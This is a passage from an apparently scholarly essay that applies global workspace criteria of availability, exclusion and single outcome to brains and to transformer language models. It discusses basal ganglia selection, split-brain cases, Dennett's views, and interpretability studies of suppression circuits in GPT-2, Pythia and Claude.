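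Unseen signals to withhold a response can also reach the frontal cortex. *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* reports activity in two frontal areas involved in stopping, and responses slowed substantially when it occurred. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the meaning of each stimulus changed from trial to trial, so people could not form a lasting habit of stopping at one shape. Unseen no-go signals still slowed their responses and helped them stop. This effect is more flexible than a practised reflex, but it was limited to whether and how fast people pressed a key.

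In the STOP experiment, people who pressed a key despite a visible STOP responded more slowly on the next trial, by about 27 milliseconds in the first session and 15 in the second. They did not slow significantly after pressing despite a hidden STOP. The hidden word could affect the response in progress, but the process that adjusts strategy apparently either could not use it or received too weak a signal to respond.

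### Does the selected action have global access?

In the basal ganglia, the shared variable $W$ is the pattern of released and blocked channels. If this pattern releases feeding, the legs, jaws and eyes all serve feeding, as the single-outcome criterion requires. But Redgrave and colleagues point out that most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. Different parts of the striatum deal with the limbs, the mouth and the eyes, and competition can occur separately in each. Redgrave and colleagues therefore propose a higher level of selection that chooses the general course of action and favours lower-level movements that suit it. The basal ganglia could meet the criterion at this higher level, even though selection below it can have separate outcomes, as when two hands do different things.

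Availability looks much weaker here, because the selector compares saliences without needing the details of the movements. Those details travel directly from each command system to the motor circuits, and the basal ganglia only unblock one of the lines. Selection therefore seems to let one system act without sending its plan to the others, unlike the blackboard in Baars's auditorium, which displays a message to every expert.

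The experiments with hidden signals don't prove that the winning action is unavailable for report. The participants knew which key they had pressed, but couldn't report the hidden signal, which was one of the influences on the competition between actions. Minor actions such as swallowing or shifting in a chair are better evidence, since people perform them all day and can rarely say afterwards when they did. But someone asked at the right moment could probably say that she was swallowing.

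A person can also report the winner indirectly, by sensing the movement it produces. If an experimenter released an arm movement by stimulating someone's brain, the person could describe it because she saw and felt her arm move. Her answer would look like evidence of access to $W$, although it came from her senses. To avoid this confusion, a test would have to ask her which movement was coming before it began, or prevent the movement from starting after the basal ganglia had selected it.

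The motor circuits come close to meeting even the strict exclusion criterion. Redgrave and colleagues say a good selector must prevent "distortion", their term for interference by losing competitors after the contest is over. But the losing signals are not excluded from other consumers. Someone who is eating because hunger won can still say that she is thirsty, plan to buy a drink and remember later that she wanted one. Losing the contest over her movements did not remove whatever global access thirst had.

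### Theories that place experience below the cortex

Some theorists would object to treating the basis of action selection as merely local. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) argues that the upper brainstem can support experience by itself. An animal has to combine information about its surroundings, its needs and its possible next actions. In his account, midbrain structures such as the superior colliculus do this in a common, body-centred model of the world, which is the basic form of consciousness. His evidence includes children born without most of their cerebral cortex, many of whom smile, laugh and show preferences for familiar people and tunes.

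*What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (Barron and Klein, 2016) extends the argument to animals with no cortex. Barron and Klein argue that the vertebrate midbrain supports a basic capacity for experience by simulating the animal's moving body in its surroundings. They find structures in the insect brain that do a similar job, and conclude that insects probably have experiences too. In their view, nematode worms lack such a simulation and respond to immediate stimuli.

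These arguments concern experience and do not show that action selection makes information globally available. A child or a bee might feel something without being able to report it or reason about it. If so, competition between actions could affect what a creature experiences without determining what gains global access, and tests for global access would miss this kind of experience.

The evidence for such experience is indirect. Critics of Merker can reply that some of the children retain pieces of cortex, or that brainstem circuits could produce smiles and preferences without any feeling. Action selection alone also does not require the kind of model that Merker, Barron and Klein describe. Prescott and colleagues' robot chose between actions by comparing a few saliences, without simulating a body in its surroundings. To support the subcortical theories, an animal would have to do something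 that comparing saliences cannot explain, such as finding its way to a place it cannot currently perceive.

### Basal ganglia loops and working memory

Only some of the output of the basal ganglia goes to circuits for movement. According to LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning*, each region of the frontal cortex has its own circuit through the basal ganglia, which runs from the region to the striatum, on to the output cells, and back through the thalamus. Redgrave and colleagues accordingly include cognitive resources among the things that systems compete for, and they cite evidence that some of these circuits return to a different part of the cortex from where they began.

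Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a computer model in 2006 in which such loops control working memory. Suppose someone is trying to remember a telephone number while a colleague reads out prices. The prefrontal cortex keeps the digits it already has as long as the basal ganglia maintain their inhibition, and takes in a new item when they release a channel. Fiona McNab and Torkel Klingberg found some support for this idea in 2008. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia rose before people had to ignore irrelevant items, and stronger activity, especially in the globus pallidus, was associated with fewer irrelevant items in memory. This correlation does not show that the basal ganglia controlled what entered memory.

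If the model is right, the same mechanism that releases a movement can help decide which digit a person will be able to say, write down or add to another number. The basal ganglia would then help settle a competition for global access, although the cortex holds and distributes the digit. As with the two groups of cells in visual cortex, inspecting the selector alone could not distinguish this competition from one over chewing. A motor loop and a memory loop can also settle on different winners at the same moment, as when someone keeps repeating a telephone number to herself while reaching for a cup.

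## How many consumers and how much agreement the criteria require

The literal wording of the criteria is less decisive than it seems, because whether the single-outcome criterion holds depends on which consumers the experimenter lists. For example, someone might repeat a telephone number while reaching for a cup. If the list includes both her speech and her arm, no single winner explains what she does, and the criterion fails. If the list leaves out her arm, the criterion may hold.

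There is still a serious argument for the words "all" and "once", which exclude cases that weaker criteria would admit. Most signals are well connected, so if two consumers were enough for availability, nearly any signal with a few branching connections would qualify. In binocular rivalry, for example, the dominant image steers the eyes and changes pupil size, so even a winner confined to vision and its reflexes would have two consumers. If agreement were enough to count as a single outcome, three separate contests would qualify whenever one candidate was much stronger than the others.

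Read literally, the criteria exclude the human brain, which fails the first one, but admit some trivial systems. *The specificity problem* describes an example from the philosopher Henry Shevlin, in which computers synchronize their clocks through the network time protocol. If they all follow one server that chooses between two time signals, they meet the literal criteria, because every computer receives the chosen time, the rejected signal affects none of them, and a single choice determines what they all display.

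### No content reaches every process

Recalling a philosopher's name can affect speech, typing and reasoning, but not the circuits that regulate body temperature. Baars allowed for this by limiting the broadcast to processors that can interpret the message. Other cases are less clear. Schwitzgebel points out that people adjust their posture in response to many sources of information that they cannot fully report, so this information is widely used yet partly missing from speech. A defender of all-or-none entry can reply that some experiences are too brief or subtle for people to report with confidence.

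Published versions of workspace theory differ on how widely the workspace must broadcast. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Juliani and colleagues require the workspace to interact with some modules, while Butlin and colleagues and VanRullen and Kanai require broadcast to every module. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) refer to broadcasting to "all receiving processors", which is almost true by definition, since a processor that receives nothing is not a receiving processor. They also accept a large exception for routine tasks. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's J-space, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache count this in favour of the theory because continuing a text is routine.

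So the premise that two consumers are too few is sound, but "all" is no remedy until someone says which consumers matter.

### The specificity problem

For humans, researchers can start from what people do with the things they notice, but they have no such starting point for other systems. Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, argues that most theories of consciousness are hard to apply to other animals and machines, because their architecture is unlikely to match the human one exactly. He calls this the specificity problem. For workspace theory, the problem includes whether a system needs particular human modules, such as those for planning or for memories of past events.

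*The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post on Shevlin's paper, describes the four answers he surveys. Conservatism requires most or all of the human features, so it counts few species besides our own as conscious. Liberalism accepts any system with the theory's general dynamics, including the synchronised clocks. Incrementalism treats consciousness as a matter of degree. Rejectionism holds that the question has no factual answer.

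Shevlin prefers a mixed method. Jonathan Birch had proposed looking for abilities that go with consciousness in humans, such as quickly reversing a learned rule when the rewards change. Shevlin would use these abilities to pick out candidates, then use theories of consciousness to examine their internal organisation. If a lancelet, a small, simple relative of the vertebrates, showed several of these abilities, the next step would be to study its nervous system. The second step matters most for artificial systems, because an engineer could build a machine to show the abilities without the organisation that supports them in humans.

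Peter Carruthers defends rejectionism. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he identifies experience with a kind of globally broadcast content, perceptual detail that a person need not have put into concepts. He argues that any given state is either experienced or not. Someone who sees only a vague shape in the mist still definitely has an experience of a vague shape. This raises no difficulty for humans, because he takes human broadcasting to be all-or-none as well. In other animals, though, the systems that receive the broadcast resemble human ones to varying degrees and only in some respects. Each of us learns the concept of experience from our own case, and nothing in that concept fixes how much resemblance is enough for experience, so any line we drew would be a stipulation.

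Carruthers draws the same conclusion about human infants and some adults with brain damage. A reader objected that we regard people as conscious even after an injury takes away their language. Carruthers replied that such intuitions should be given no weight because they vary so much from person to person. Simon, reviewing Carruthers's 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, reports that Carruthers thinks the lack of a fact about consciousness makes no moral difference, since consciousness is not what matters morally.

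Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, argues that Carruthers's argument relies on a double standard. It allows science to overturn the intuition that there is always a definite answer about experience, but not the intuition that experience has no degrees. Birch adds that many animals may share a core broadcast mechanism. If so, researchers could look for that mechanism instead of asking whether an animal's consumers resemble ours. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, argues that Carruthers's reasoning would also leave no facts about human consciousness. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, attacks Carruthers's position as a form of nihilism.

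The double standard seems to me a real weakness, but the criteria don't depend on who wins.

The criteria concern access, and researchers can test whether a monkey uses the colour of a fruit both to plan a route and to choose between two rewards. Carruthers agrees that many such facts about animal minds remain to be learned. But his argument also needs the premise that experience has no degrees, and the definition of access does not rule out degrees.

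### Choosing the consumers

A researcher can choose consumers by their function. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* lists verbal report, planning, reasoning and decision-making as the usual recipients of the broadcast. Such a list makes studies comparable, and a researcher can fix it before seeing any results. But the list describes humans, so an animal without speech fails one item however freely it uses a content elsewhere, which is a mild form of conservatism.

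Counting consumers avoids this bias, but the count depends on how the researcher divides the system. Suppose she distinguishes 20 motor circuits and four other consumers, one each for speech, memory, planning and evaluation. A content that reaches only the motor circuits reaches 83 per cent of the consumers, and one that reaches only the other four reaches 17 per cent. If she treats the motor circuits as a single consumer, the figures become 20 and 80 per cent, which reverses the ranking without any change in the system.

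The remaining option is to ask whether a new task can use the content. This comes closest to what workspace theorists want to explain. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, quotes a 1976 passage in which the psychologist Paul Rozin suggested that specialised abilities begin tightly wired into the system they serve and become accessible to other systems during evolution.

Dennett also mentions an experiment by Debner and Jacoby (1994) that shows how such a test can work. People saw a word and then had to complete a word stem with any other word. After TABLE, for instance, they might complete TAB as TABOO. They could follow the instruction only if they had been aware of the first word. When it appeared too briefly for them to be aware of it, they tended to complete the stem with that word. The unseen word had reached a process that completes stems, but people could not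 use it to follow the instruction to avoid that word.

A recruitment task may create the access it was meant to detect, as with the language model's character count. Animals need training where people need only an instruction, and hundreds of training trials may build a route that did not exist before. Researchers can reduce this problem by training an animal on the rule with some contents and testing it with other contents.

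It is probably best to use functions to draw up the list of consumers, and then test each one with new tasks. Numbers become useful once the list is fixed. The synchronised clocks then fail because they can display the time but can't use it for any new task.

### Does anything settle the contest once?

The case for "once" is stronger than the case for "all", because separate contests that happen to agree are different from one contest with one broadcast. But "once" can mean that one mechanism selects the winner for every consumer, or that the selection happens at a particular moment. Daniel Dennett's work challenges both ideas, especially the second.

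Dennett proposed the Multiple Drafts model in 1991, and Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) developed it in *Time and the Observer*. They reject what they call the Cartesian Theater, a place in the brain where everything comes together for an observer. In their model, many processes interpret and revise contents in parallel over hundreds of milliseconds. A person asked the same question at different times may give different accounts, and no version is the true one.

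They illustrate the difficulty with sound and light. Light travels faster, but the brain takes longer to process it. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds later for a light than for a sound, which is about the time sound needs to travel 10 metres. A sound and a flash produced together 10 metres away should therefore trigger button presses at about the same time. Another response could give a different distance, so the button presses don't show that the two reach consciousness together. If one signal arrives first at one process and second at another, there may be no general answer to which came first.

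When two spots of different colours flash in quick succession at different places, people see one spot move and change colour halfway. The brain can't produce the second colour before it has registered the second flash, so the order of events in the experience need not match the order of events in the brain. A participant's fast key press and later description may therefore reflect different stages of the same process, and a disagreement between them need not show that two contests took place.

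Dennett later replaced the image of drafts with a more political one, "fame in the brain". Contents compete for influence, or clout, and no central authority assigns it. He describes the losing contents as semi-finalists and also-rans whose effects researchers can still trace. One example is from patients with extinction, who notice an object on its own but miss it when another appears on the other side.

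Fame in this sense requires more than availability. Dennett imagines a novelist whose face is about to appear on a magazine cover when an earthquake takes over the news. The novelist has everything needed for fame but does not become famous, because fame consists in what happens afterward. Dennett therefore denies that consciousness is just a disposition. The availability criterion counts what idle consumers could do, so it would count readers the novelist never reached. That is reasonable for a criterion of access, but passing it wouldn't satisfy Dennett.

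The case against him rests on the evidence for all-or-none entry, such as the two separate levels of brain activity near the threshold of hearing. Dehaene and Naccache allow that a content in the workspace can vary in intensity, but hold that it is either present or absent. This evidence does bear on "once", because if the consumers switched on and off independently, total activity would often lie between the two levels. Since little activity lies there, the consumers contributing to the signal seem to switch together.

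But a shared fluctuation in the input could also make them switch together, and the hearing experiment tested whether people noticed a sound, not which of two sounds won. Dennett accepts that competition in the brain has thresholds with strikingly different consequences on either side. The two views are therefore closer than their slogans make them sound. Both are compatible with a contest that takes a few hundred milliseconds to settle, and an experimenter can require one outcome per episode without requiring that it occur at a single instant. The remaining dispute is whether all consumers work with the same content once the contest has settled.

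### Two outcomes in one person

In split-brain patients, the consumers sometimes disagree. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. In a test by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a patient saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained the shovel by saying that it was needed to clean out the chicken shed.

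If we treat the patient as one system, he fails the single-outcome criterion, because his speech responded to the claw and his left hand to the snow. If we treat each hemisphere as a system with its own consumers, each may meet the criterion. But without some restriction on how we divide systems, the criterion would be impossible to fail, since one could describe three separate contests as three workspaces with one consumer each. A researcher should therefore divide a system only where there is independent evidence of a division, such as the surgical cut, and only if each part has several consumers that agree among themselves.

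The split may also be less complete than this test suggests. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could indicate where an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Apparently only some information had reached consumers in both hemispheres, so the number of outcomes may depend on the content.

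The same question could arise in other systems without surgery. Schwitzgebel mentions octopuses, whose nervous systems are spread through their bodies and often work without a shared centre. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably partitioned language model could have two J-spaces that occasionally disagree.

### Measuring degrees

For availability, an experimenter can measure how far an intervention on $W$ carries each consumer towards the output proper to $b$:

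$$r_i = \frac{p_i - c_i}{d_i - c_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is how often $C_i$ gives that output after the experimenter sets $W$ to $b$, $c_i$ is how often it does so when $a$ has won and nobody intervenes, and $d_i$ is how often it does so when it receives $b$ directly. If the three rates are 77, 5 and 95 per cent, $r_i$ is $72/90 = 0.8$. The share of consumers reached is the proportion whose $r_i$ exceeds a cut-off chosen beforehand, such as 0.5. An average would be less informative because it would not show whether any consumer received nothing. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 have the same average as four values of 0.6.

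For exclusion, the natural measure is the loser's remaining influence compared with the winner's:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{change in } Y_i \text{ when only the loser changes}}{\text{change in } Y_i \text{ when only } W \text{ changes by the same amount}}$$

$L_i$ is 0 under strict exclusion and 1 when the loser matters as much as the winner. In the network that sends both numbers everywhere, changing the loser from 5 to 8 raises every readout by 3. Changing $W$ from 5 to 8 raises the readout of the doubling consumer by 6, that of the consumer that adds one by 3, and that of the squaring consumer by 39, so the same leak gives $L_i$ values of 0.5, 1 and about 0.08. An experimenter who measured only the squaring consumer might conclude that the loser hardly mattered. She should also measure $L_i$ separately for practised and new tasks, because stimuli that people do not see mainly affect responses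 they have prepared.

For a single outcome, she can make the candidates equally strong and record how often two consumers' readouts point to the same winner. If $A$ is this rate and $A_0$ the rate expected from independent contests, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

is 0 for independent contests and 1 for perfect agreement. With two balanced candidates, $A_0$ is 0.5. Imperfect readouts lower $\kappa$ even when there is only one contest. If each readout independently indicates the wrong winner 10 per cent of the time, two consumers of one broadcast agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of trials, and $\kappa$ is 0.64. The experimenter can estimate these errors from trials on which one candidate is far stronger, and compare the observed agreement with 82 per cent instead of 100.

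Researchers also need to report agreement for each pair of consumers. Suppose a split-brain patient has two consumers in each hemisphere, and they agree perfectly within a hemisphere but only at chance level across hemispheres. Two of the six pairs have a $\kappa$ of 1 and the other four have a $\kappa$ of 0, so the average is 0.33. Four loosely linked consumers could produce the same average with every pair at 0.33, and only the separate values would show that the patient has two well-organised groups.

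None of these measures has a threshold for how much is enough. In the slides for his talk *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) objects that degrees of consciousness presuppose a measure of similarity, and that similarity between minds is unlikely to lie along a single dimension. This objection is a good reason to keep the three measures separate. A researcher who needs a yes or no can compare them with those for two other contents in the same system, one that she knows is confined to a single circuit and one that the system can put to many new uses.

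## Inhibition and rivalry between attention heads

Attention heads can suppress a content in two ways, although transformers have no inhibitory cells. A head can add a vector to the residual stream that lowers a particular token's logit, or it can change which positions another head attends to. Researchers have traced circuits for both kinds of suppression, mostly in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. These circuits are the obvious candidates for local inhibition in a transformer, but measurements at one output can't show how far a circuit's effect reaches.

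### Copy suppression

A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so language models often do well by copying. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", however, copying produces "love" when the right word is "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one head in GPT-2 Small mainly counteracts such predictions. They call it L10H7, for head 7 in layer 10. The count starts at zero, so only one layer comes after it. The process has three steps:

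1. At the word "and", earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love", which the text already contains.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. It adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The second step depends on how a head sets its attention. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. L10H7's query reflects the word the model is about to predict. Working from the head's weights, McDougall and colleagues found that for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the query produced by predicting a token matched that token's key better than any other token's. In a similar check of the third step, they found that 84.70 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary were among the ten whose logits the head lowered most when it attended to them.

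Suppose only three words are possible and L10H7 would lower the logit of "love" by 2.5 if all its attention were on that word. Its attention weight on "love" is 0.8, so it lowers the logit by 2.

| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 6 | 70.5% | 4 | 24.5% |
| war | 5 | 25.9% | 5 | 66.5% |
| friendship | 3 | 3.5% | 3 | 9.0% |

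"War" becomes the most likely token although its logit hasn't changed. The head doesn't specifically promote "war", so the probability of "friendship" rises by the same factor of about 2.6.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that the head does. They kept its attention only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the logits of those tokens. They then measured how far the model's output distribution had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The share explained is

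$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{deleted}}} = 0.769$$

where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{deleted}}$ is the divergence when they replace the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average. So if deleting that contribution moved the distribution by 0.100, keeping only copy suppression would move it by about 0.023.

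The 76.9 per cent figure covers only what L10H7 adds directly to the output, not its influence through later components. In a separate test, most of the head's effect on the model's prediction error was direct, and up to half of the rest went through L11H10, a head in the last layer that also suppresses copying.

L10H7 works on most of the vocabulary and in all sorts of web text, but nearly all of its known effect is on the choice of the next token. The availability criterion concerns the number of consumers, so a wide range of inputs doesn't help to meet it. The head also leaves the vector at the position of "love" unchanged, so other heads can still get the information that the text mentioned love by attending to that position.

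McDougall and colleagues found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found suppression in a task where it is plainly useful, listing several answers to one question. If a model has to list French cities and has already written "Paris", it should not write "Paris" again. They report that the models they studied first promote all the answers, including those already given. Attention then suppresses the answers already given, and the MLPs amplify the suppression. But "Paris" has lost only the competition to be the next item. To meet the exclusion criterion, a test would have to show that the model could no longer use "Paris" for other tasks, such as saying which city it had listed first.

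### Completing a name

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was higher than the repeated name's 99.3 per cent of the time, and 3.56 higher on average.

Some of the heads respond to the repetition of "John". Their output goes to four "S-inhibition heads" ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence). These heads change the queries of three "name mover heads" so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to most into the output.

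A small example shows how this favours "Mary". Suppose a name mover's query matches both names equally well, so it gives each a weight of 0.5, and that it adds 4 to the logit of a name it attends to fully. Both names then gain 2. If the S-inhibition heads lower the attention score for "John" by 2, the weights become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the name mover adds about 3.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John". The logit of "John" is lower because the name mover copies less of that name, not because any head has reduced the logit directly.

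Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, do lower the logit of a name, surprisingly the correct one. Wang and colleagues called them "negative name movers" and speculated that they limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. McDougall and colleagues explain the heads' behaviour as copy suppression. "Mary" is already in the text and the name movers are predicting it, so the two heads lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer.

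Heads in other models suppress the wrong name instead. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected one suppressing head in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended strongly to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, which favored the correct name. Suppression appeared later in training than copying. This order fits one of McDougall and colleagues' suggestions, that such heads form to correct crude copying, but it can't establish the cause by itself.

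Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and used the results to replace only what one head sends to a particular recipient. When they replaced what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". One signal thus governs several recipients. These all add to the same logits, so it makes more sense to treat them as one consumer, like a group of motor circuits that all move the same arm, than to treat the signal as a very small broadcast.

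The circuit contributes to more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that largely the same heads copy the answer in a task about the colours of objects as in the task about names. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was noisy and did not help. When the researchers intervened to make these heads behave as they do with names, accuracy rose sharply. This reuse across tasks does not show that several consumers can use the same winner in one episode, because in both tasks the model only had to produce the next word.

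A test for a single outcome requires two balanced candidates, and one variation comes close to this. It adds a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives someone a bottle of milk, so that both names occur twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23 on these texts, and the model gave "John" the higher logit in about 23 per cent of them. Also asking who received the milk, or what "she" did next, could show whether the other answers changed along with the name. Wang and colleagues recorded only the competition between the two names at the last position.

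Exclusion would be harmful here because "John" is still the right answer to the question of who gave the drink, even though it is the wrong word to put after "gave a drink to". A model that could not use "John" at all whenever it wrote "Mary" would quickly lose track of the story.

### A remembered fact against a statement in the text

In the name task, both candidates come from the text, but a model may also have to choose between an answer in the text and one it learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with false capitals. Pythia-1.4b gave the false capital 26 per cent of the time, the true one 43 per cent of the time, and neither the rest of the time.

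Yu and colleagues looked for heads that raised the logit of the remembered city relative to the stated one. When they multiplied the contribution of one such "memory head" by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86.2 per cent of the time and the true one 4 per cent. A negative factor reverses a head's contribution rather than removing it, so a head that had promoted "Warsaw" now suppressed it. The result shows that one head can control this answer, but not that it normally determines it. Strengthening the same head raised the share of true capitals only from 43 to 50 per cent.

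The memory head promoted geographical words rather than facts in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a dataset about products, people and other subjects, both kinds of answer became less frequent and invalid answers became more frequent.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used that dataset to make prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small favoured the word from the prompt, here "Google", in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases. The two heads that most helped the true answer, "Apple", were again L10H7 and L11H10, which accounted for about 70 per cent of all the heads' contributions in favour of the fact. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple".

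Ablating both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share from 4 to 50 per cent. The same change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share from 30 to 50 per cent.

These effects are large, but the heads are a poor candidate for the shared variable $W$. Strengthening them only suppresses "Google", so the next-ranked word takes its place. It doesn't set $W$ to "Apple", because nothing in the heads' output represents Apple.

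Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this when they repeated the experiment with new conditions in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. When they changed the second sentence to a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 Small gave the fact in about half of 4,329 cases without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads reduced the number of answers copied from the prompt to 175, but in more than 1,300 cases the model gave a word that was neither the fact nor the word in the prompt.

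Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main results in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B but found a weakness in the original data. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned cars or computers, and many of their subjects, such as "Honda Aviator", contained the answer. For most other subjects, the model still usually followed the prompt after the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither disabling the head that most favoured the prompt nor strengthening the two that most favoured the fact had much effect, and the share of factual answers rose only from 15 to 22 per cent. Larger models may spread this function over more heads, or scoring heads by their direct effect on logits may miss the important ones.

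Later papers also question whether these heads have anything to do with facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that they suppress copying of any kind. If so, they should suppress "Apple" even when the prompt correctly says that Apple developed the iPhone. The paper concludes that the heads may have only a limited ability to suppress false statements selectively. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. A researcher therefore can't be sure that changing one head will push a model towards the intended source.

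There is also some evidence that losing mechanisms keep working. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) compared heads that favour copying an answer with heads that favour the correct one, in Pythia and in the newer OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models. Silencing the copying heads had as large an effect at one point in training as at a much later one, so they stayed active when control of the answer switched. In contrast, when two cortical units strongly inhibit each other, the loser stops firing. A head can lose simply because other heads add more to the residual stream.

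Behavioural results also suggest that exclusion is incomplete. *Task Matters* (2025) gave models tasks that depended to different degrees on the text and on remembered knowledge. Conflict between the two made models less accurate both when they had to follow the text against what they remembered and when they had to rely on memory alone, but it made little difference when a task needed hardly any knowledge. The source that should have lost therefore continued to interfere. But *Task Matters* compared different tasks without controlling which source won inside the model, so the lower accuracy could also mean that the wrong source sometimes won.

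### When a familiar name allows an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) traces another inhibitory circuit, this one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised for not being able to answer.

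To explain the difference, Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. One group of features makes the model more likely to say that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user addresses the model as an assistant, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people and known answers inhibit this group, so the model answers.

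This resembles the direct pathway of the basal ganglia, which releases an action by inhibiting the cells that hold it back. In both cases, inhibition removes an obstacle without specifying what happens next. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the intervention allowed the model to answer without supplying the answer itself. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

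The reverse intervention was less reliable. Weakening the "known answer" features for Michael Jordan only sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical", and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

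The earlier study *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) supports the general picture. It found directions for known and unknown names in another language model. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Deleting the strongest "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals.

This circuit is the most likely of those described here to have wider effects, because many processes could use information about whether a name is familiar. It might affect whether a model searches the web, how much confidence it expresses, or whether it asks if the user has misspelt the name. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features at work when they asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and it named one he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently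 because the model recognised his name, and with substantial inhibition of these features it eventually declined to answer. But this was again a choice between answering and declining, so both questions test the same use of the information.

### Which readouts the experiments used

For each of the four circuits, the studies measured a single answer, though its form varied. The last column of the table gives one other use of each content that a researcher could measure.

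| Circuit | Readout | A further use to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Probabilities of the next token | Saying which words came before "and" |
| Name completion | Logit difference between two names | Saying who gave the drink |
| Fact against context | The next word, or the city in one sentence | Naming the river that flows through Poland's capital |
| "Can't answer" | Whether the model answers or declines | Deciding whether to look the name up |

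The single-outcome criterion is met trivially because there is only one readout. Availability was not tested, and neither was exclusion, since nobody checked whether the model could still use the suppressed content for another purpose. It is therefore unknown whether these circuits have global reach. For example, if the memory head also influenced the answer to the question about the river, a model that had accepted London as Poland's capital would answer "the Thames" instead of "the Vistula".

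The text a model writes can make a local effect look global. Once the model has written "London", every later token can depend on that word, so if it then answers "the Thames", the answer could come from reading "London" rather than from the state that produced "London". Returning the model to the same state before each question avoids this problem.

Copy suppression by L10H7 is the only case with positive evidence of a narrow effect, because most of the head's influence goes directly to the output and only one later layer can use the rest. It would be a good example of local inhibition to compare with a supposed contest over global access, if the comparison uses the same model.

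## Testing whether one intervention switches every readout

The researchers who traced circuits of attention heads measured one answer at a time, so their results don't show how many consumers a winning content reaches. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic came much closer to testing availability in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They replaced one content with another inside the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared its answers to several questions about that content. If the J-space is the shared variable $W$, replacing France with China should change the answers about the country's capital, main language and continent alike.

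### The Jacobian lens and the swap

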